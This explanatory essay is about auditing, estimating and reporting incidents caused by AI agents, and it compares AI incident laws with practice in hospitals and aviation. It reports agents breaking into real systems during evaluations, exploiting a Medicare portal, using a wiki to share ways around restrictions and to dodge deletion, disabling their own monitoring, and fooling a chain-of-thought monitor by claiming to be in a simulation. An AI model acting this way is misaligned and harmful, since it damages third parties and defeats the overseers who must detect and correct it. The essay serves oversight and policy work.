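Suppose an operator reads 300 randomly chosen sessions out of 10,000 and finds no incidents. If 1% of all sessions contained an incident, the chance of finding none would be just under 5%, so she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of sessions read gives roughly the same limit. But 1% of 10,000 is 100, so there could still be anywhere from zero to about 100 incidents, and the audit can't show where in that range the true number lies. To lower the limit to ten incidents,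 staff would have to read about 2,600 sessions and find none.

The calculation assumes that readers recognise every incident they come across. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 200. The manager can test the readers by mixing altered transcripts into the sample. She also has to draw the sample from all sessions, including those the monitor doesn't cover, but she can't sample a session that nobody logged.

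### Anthropic's search for rare incidents

Random audits work badly for incidents that are serious but very rare. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

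In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests run with Irregular, an outside company, had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

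The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed any of them, nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 runs would have had a 1.3% chance of including at least one of them, and the sample would have needed about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. For incidents this rare, an operator needs to search the whole record for a specific warning sign, such as a connection to an outside address. The operator learns little from this search about incidents that don't leave the sign.

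Anthropic's first search also missed an incident. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found more runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

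Finding the four known incidents is a useful but small test of the search. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. The staff who designed the search also knew about these four beforehand, which may have made them easier to catch.

Anthropic also tested new monitors that read the chain of thought after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. The large scan is still good evidence that break-ins like these were rare in Anthropic's records, but it doesn't show how common milder incidents were.

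Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. The evidence went unnoticed in the transcripts for months because nobody had looked for it. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. But most operators have far fewer transcripts. A program could cheaply search the warehouse's 10,000 sessions for unfamiliar addresses.

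### Comparing two sources

An operator with two separate lists of incidents can estimate how many are on neither. Suppose the warehouse agent reported 40 incidents last year and people reviewing the logs found 50, with 20 incidents on both lists. The reviewers found 20 of the agent's 40, so they seem to find about half of all incidents. If so, their 50 are half of the total:

40 × 50 / 20 = 100

| | Agent reported it | Agent didn't report it | Total |
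|---|---|---|---|
| Log review found it | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Log review missed it | 20 | 30 (estimated) | 50 (estimated) |
| Total | 40 | 60 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The two lists together contain 70 different incidents, so both sources missed an estimated 30 more. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. With lists this short, chance alone gives a range of roughly 80 to 125 for the total.

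The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption often fails because both sources find the same easy cases. A failed scanner produces an error message that both the agent and the reviewers can read, while a pallet crushed out of a camera's sight may leave no evidence for either of them. If there were another 50 incidents that left no evidence, the lists would be the same, but the true total would be 150.

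A careless procedure can produce the same error. Suppose the reviewers read the agent's reports before they start, and so find ten more of the incidents on its list. They now have 60 incidents, 30 of which are also on the agent's list, so the estimated total is 40 × 60 / 30 = 80. The estimate of incidents on neither list falls from 30 to 10, although the actual number of incidents in the warehouse is the same.

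Mistakes in matching raise the estimated total instead. If the agent gave the wrong pallet number for five of the 20 shared incidents, the reviewers might count only 15 as shared, which gives an estimate of about 133. They should compare times and places as well as pallet numbers.

The sources an operator compares should miss incidents for different reasons, so a physical stock count complements the agent's reports better than a second model's reading of the same transcripts does.

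### What hospitals miss

Hospital reporting systems can miss much of the harm to patients, even when trained staff run them. The inspector general of the US health department had reviewers look for harm in the medical records of 770 patients discharged in October 2018, all covered by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. In 2023 the inspector general asked hospitals whether their systems had picked up 266 of these harm events. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the systems had missed 49%, and that it was unclear whether they had picked up another 16%. If they missed those too, they missed 65% in total.

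The HHS inspector general's summary, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, reports that staff often didn't consider the event to be harm or said that recording it wasn't standard practice. Many hospitals defined harm narrowly. Concealment wasn't among the main reasons hospitals gave. OR Manager (2025) adds that 20% of respondents couldn't distinguish the harm from the patient's existing illness, and 8% thought the hospital's systems should have flagged it.

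An AI agent can leave out incidents for the same reason. If the warehouse agent's instructions define an incident as a lost pallet, it may never mention a pallet that it sent to the wrong client and got back the next day. A broader definition would raise its reporting rate without making it more honest. The operator also has to use the same definition for the agent, the planted faults and the log review, or the estimates won't be comparable.

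Hospitals seem to have improved, though some of the improvement may come from counting more systems. According to TechTarget, a 2012 report by the HHS inspector general found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events. That report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, concerned incident reporting systems, while the 2025 report also counted other kinds of surveillance.

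Medical records are an imperfect check too, because hospital staff write them. If a nurse never noticed an injury, it may be missing from both the incident reports and the patient's record, so the true share of missed harm is probably higher than 49%.

Hospitals also failed to report some of the events they had recorded. Of the 94 events that their systems captured, 15 had to be reported to federal or state authorities, but HHS OIG found that hospitals had reported only five.

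### The German wiki

People outside an organisation can sometimes find incidents that it hasn't made public. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the web for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. They found that agents had turned DseWiki, a German site for programmers, into a message board, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*.

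The agents were doing timed web research and were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. They discovered they could edit the wiki and used it to exchange answers and ways around restrictions. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports about 17,000 suspected agent edits. When the site's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

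The researchers linked the edits to OpenAI through usernames and network addresses, which are circumstantial evidence. On 5 September, the day after Reuters published the story, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

It is less clear when OpenAI found out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) carries Reuters' report that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". SiliconANGLE gives evidence of an earlier date. The agents first edited the wiki on 24 May. Visits to it from OpenAI's own network, apparently by people, began on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. Somebody at OpenAI may therefore have known roughly eleven weeks before the public did.

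*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI had not given a date in its statement. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* concludes that OpenAI's monitoring missed the activity. The visits in June make this doubtful, since something must have led those people to the site. OpenAI says it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question" and so hadn't handled the wiki as a security incident. As in the hospitals, staff can know about an event that is missing from the list of incidents because of how the organisation classifies it. An operator's log review should therefore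 include bug reports and research notes as well as the incident file.

The outside search was also incomplete. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found several more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had acted without permission. Outsiders can find only activity that leaves public traces, so their count is a minimum. If OpenAI had listed the affected sites before seeing the researchers' findings, it could have used the overlap between the two lists to estimate roughly how many sites both had missed.

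Late discoveries also make recent months look better than they were. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. An operator should therefore date every count and revise it later. Anthropic's count of break-ins by Claude during its cyber tests would have been zero at the end of June 2026, three at the end of July and four by September, although all four had happened by the end of July.

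## Who checks what the operator reports?

The public usually relies on the operator's account of an incident, much as the operator relies on the agent's. Suppose the warehouse agent reports that it removed pallet 3107 by mistake and touched no other pallets. The manager copies both statements into a letter to the client. A person has signed the letter, but nobody has checked either statement. The warehouse company may also owe the client compensation, and it decides which records the client sees.

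### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and that it was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact. A camera on the car's left side had filmed the woman's legs from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected them, but never identified them as part of a person or tracked them. The car's own description of the event was therefore wrong, even though its camera had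 recorded what happened.

Cruise's staff had better information than the software. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on 3 October. In meetings with regulators that day, staff played or tried to play the full video, though poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it. Staff didn't mention the dragging. Cruise showed journalists a version that ended before the dragging, and left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA.

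The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the footage, received it on 13 October and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000. These payments total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

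Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, and said the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. But in its 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation. An outside investigator the operator chooses and pays can still do useful work, as Exponent did, but the public has reason to be cautious about what that investigator says about the operator's motives.

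### The Australian Medicare portal

Cruise's regulators at least knew there had been a collision, whereas the Australian government didn't know anything had happened until OpenAI told it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it made the portal's server carry out its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data.

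| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
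| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then took at least 29 days to email an address for security tips from the public. Another nine days passed within the government before the prime minister's office heard. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted investigators to examine why the government's systems had missed the breach.

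OpenAI said in its first email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept its access. On 18 September officials prepared a briefing for ministers that made almost the same claims in almost the same order. That same day, Services Australia's security staff were still checking their logs to see whether the model had done only what OpenAI had described. The officials may have had other grounds for these claims, but a minister reading the briefing could easily have mistaken OpenAI's account for the government's own finding.

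The account may also have changed. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the material its models had retrieved. If that refers to the Medicare portal, the first email was wrong on an important point, because stolen credentials can let an intruder back in after staff fix the original weakness.

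OpenAI apologised in that statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

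An operator that reports early risks having to correct the report. But to take the portal offline, Services Australia only needed to know which server was affected and roughly how the agent had got in.

The Australian public can't check the government's account either. A group of government agencies reviewed the incident, and Albanese released their 18 recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that he did not release the findings or the report.

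### What the law requires

Laws on AI incidents differ in what triggers a report, how soon it is due, and whether an authority can examine the evidence behind it. Unless an authority has that power, nobody can check the operator's account.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the authority can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in application) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Logs and documents, on a reasoned request |
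| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models (in application) | A serious incident, defined in much the same way | "Without undue delay" | Documents, information and access to the model |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A short statement |
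| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | A short statement |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, go furthest in regulating records. The systems must log events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An operator could break this rule by deleting a sentence from an agent's instructions the next morning, even if it only meant to fix the fault.

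None of this applies yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The duty to report incidents depends on the same classification, so in practice it is postponed too.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice gives them between 2 and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. The European Commission can demand documents and test the model, but it keeps what it receives confidential.

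In California, a developer's report must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives these reports but has no power under the act to demand the transcripts behind them. The attorney general could seek records in an enforcement case, but someone would first have to suspect that the report was false. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office is to publish only anonymised summaries each year. New York's act sets a shorter deadline but relies on the same kind of statement from the developer.

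The Medicare case embarrassed two governments, but it would probably have fallen below the threshold in both American laws. Nobody died or was injured, and the agent broke into someone else's server but did not deceive its own developer.

A shorter deadline would also have helped less than it seems, because these deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident. If a 72-hour rule had applied from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 57 days after the access instead of 83. Of those 57 days, 54 passed before anyone at OpenAI found the incident, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period.

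Australia is working on its own rules. The third of the AI review's 18 recommendations is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted it, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that acceptance creates no duty to report and sets no start date. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the government plans a regulator that can test models itself, and companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. The article also reports that the agent broke no current Australian law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

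### Federal guidance and bills in the United States

The most detailed official advice on these incidents is voluntary. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence".

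NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The incident need not harm anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

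This definition is much broader than California's. It would cover the Medicare access and probably both October cases in which OpenAI's agents disabled their own monitoring. It leaves out cases where an agent obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, because an attacker directed that action. An operator often can't tell at first whether an attacker directed the agent, so it would do better to keep the same evidence in either case.

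The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises practices for evidence and reporting. Operators should keep tamper-resistant, timestamped logs, including tool calls that the system rejected. People should verify the key facts, and models from outside the agent's own family should cross-check them. The investigators at OpenAI did not arrange such a cross-check when they gave most of their reading to Sol. Operators should also notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those that weren't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff.

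The advice on transcripts would have changed the Medicare case most. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", but Services Australia had to arrange a call to learn more. If its staff had received the transcript on the first day, they could have compared each of the agent's commands with their own server logs.

Operators should meet their legal reporting duties first, then voluntarily share details with NIST and the NSA. The last practice, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, is to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Nobody can enforce these practices, but according to the National Law Review article, courts and insurers will probably start treating them as a standard of reasonable care.

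TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* objects that NIST's practices address the companies that run agents, not the organisations whose systems the agents enter. Its author co-founded the security firm Mitiga and has an interest in selling protection to those organisations, but the point is sound. The victim's own logs are the records an AI company is least able to edit. The article advises keeping them for a long time because disclosure can be slow. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

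NIST intends to revise its main guide to incident response and to examine how logging and the sharing of technical evidence need to change, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Several bills in Congress would go beyond advice. S. 5601, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September, would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents that pose an acute risk to national security. The Vanguard USA reported in October that the bill was with the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Indian Express describes two others, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as bipartisan proposals for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, believes the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but told the paper he couldn't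 be sure because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

### How aviation does it

Airlines also have reasons to describe their own accidents favourably, so aviation law gives investigators control of the evidence. Large airliners carry two crash-protected recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. In the United States, an operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and recorders until investigators take custody of them.

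The NTSB can enter premises, inspect records and issue subpoenas. It lets manufacturers and airlines take part, because their engineers know the aircraft, but it decides the probable cause itself. It can't fine anyone, and nobody may use its final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The law also forbids it to publish cockpit recordings, so it releases a transcript of the relevant parts. People can therefore speak to the investigators at somewhat less risk, while the public still gets a detailed account that the airline didn't write.

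Confidential reporting covers events that fall short of an accident. Since 1976, NASA has run a system where pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns. If somebody reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty. NASA runs the system instead of the regulator because people would be less willing to confess to the body that can take away their licence.

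Investigators can't use legal powers to recover a record that nobody kept. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The cockpit recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so new sound replaced the recording of the blowout. Investigators also asked Boeing for its records of the factory work on the panel, and Boeing said it had none. An investigator with a subpoena would face the same problem after an AI incident if the company deletes its transcripts after 30 days.

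One weakness in the comparison with AI is that an AI incident can be harder to notice than a plane crash. No human noticed the Medicare access for weeks. Someone investigating AI incidents would often have nothing to investigate until somebody searched the logs, so a system that encourages employees to report what they find may matter even more than in aviation.

### Should outside investigation be compulsory?

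Supporters of compulsory investigation want an investigator who can choose which records to examine and doesn't need the operator's goodwill. When researchers from METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set the terms, including the period they could cover. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the researchers saw only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more.

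The Cruise case also supports this view. Both the reports and the video came from Cruise, but only the video showed the dragging. Once the DMV had the video, it no longer had to rely on a summary. A law that entitles an authority only to a short statement leaves it dependent on the operator's summary, roughly as the regulators were on the morning of 3 October.

Companies object that giving outsiders access would expose trade secrets, such as how they train and instruct their models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, replies that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Her examples show that access is workable, but companies are right to worry, because a competitor could learn a lot from thousands of transcripts. One possible compromise, based on the rule for cockpit recordings,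 is to let investigators read everything but publish only what their findings depend on.

The security objection is harder to answer. Transcripts of an attack can contain working methods for breaking into real systems, and a government office that collected them from every developer would be an obvious target for spies. But investigators don't have to take copies away. The researchers at OpenAI could read the logs only in the company's offices, and a law could keep that restriction but let the investigator decide which logs to open and how long to stay. Running the models involved would require stricter precautions, and a developer might sometimes be reasonable to refuse.

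Some also fear that compulsory investigations would discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Suppose, for example, that disclosing an incident costs an operator £1 million in lost business and staff time, while keeping quiet carries a 10% chance of being found out, which would cost £20 million. Keeping quiet then costs £2 million on average, so an operator that cares only about money will disclose. If each disclosure also brings a compulsory investigation that costs the operator another £2 million, disclosing costs £3 million and the operator will keep quiet.

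A legislature can reverse this in several ways. In the example, the operator would disclose again if the chance of discovery rose above 15%, or if the cost of getting caught rose above £30 million. Raising the chance of discovery requires whistleblower protection, outside searches like the one that found the German wiki, and victims who keep their own logs. A legislature can also lower the penalties for operators that report promptly, as aviation's ten-day rule does and Australia's plan might. The fear is therefore a good argument against adding only compulsory investigations, but not against a scheme that also rewards disclosure.

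An investigator could also have too many cases. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and its author's own tally is over 80. The article estimates that about half reached an outside party. If the law required an investigation only in those cases, there would have been roughly 15 to 40 investigations in four months. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so the investigator would need a permanent staff. The NTSB handles more than a thousand aviation accidents a year, but it investigates most briefly and saves its largest teams for the worst.

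Requiring investigation only when an incident affects someone outside the company seems a sensible place to start. Those people never agreed to rely on the operator's word, and they often hold records that an investigator can check it against. Internal near-misses could go to a confidential reporting system instead. The operator shouldn't be the only one to decide which incidents qualify, because an agent's report that it affected nobody outside the company may itself need checking.

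A government investigator needs checking as well, particularly when the government's own security has failed. Australia's review involved Services Australia, whose systems had failed to detect the intrusion, and the review's findings remain unpublished. The NTSB publishes its reports with much of the underlying evidence, so outside engineers can dispute its conclusions. An investigator of AI incidents could publish redacted transcripts and a list of what it had removed. Similarly, the warehouse manager's letter to the client who lost pallet 3107 could include the gateway log's entries for that pallet.
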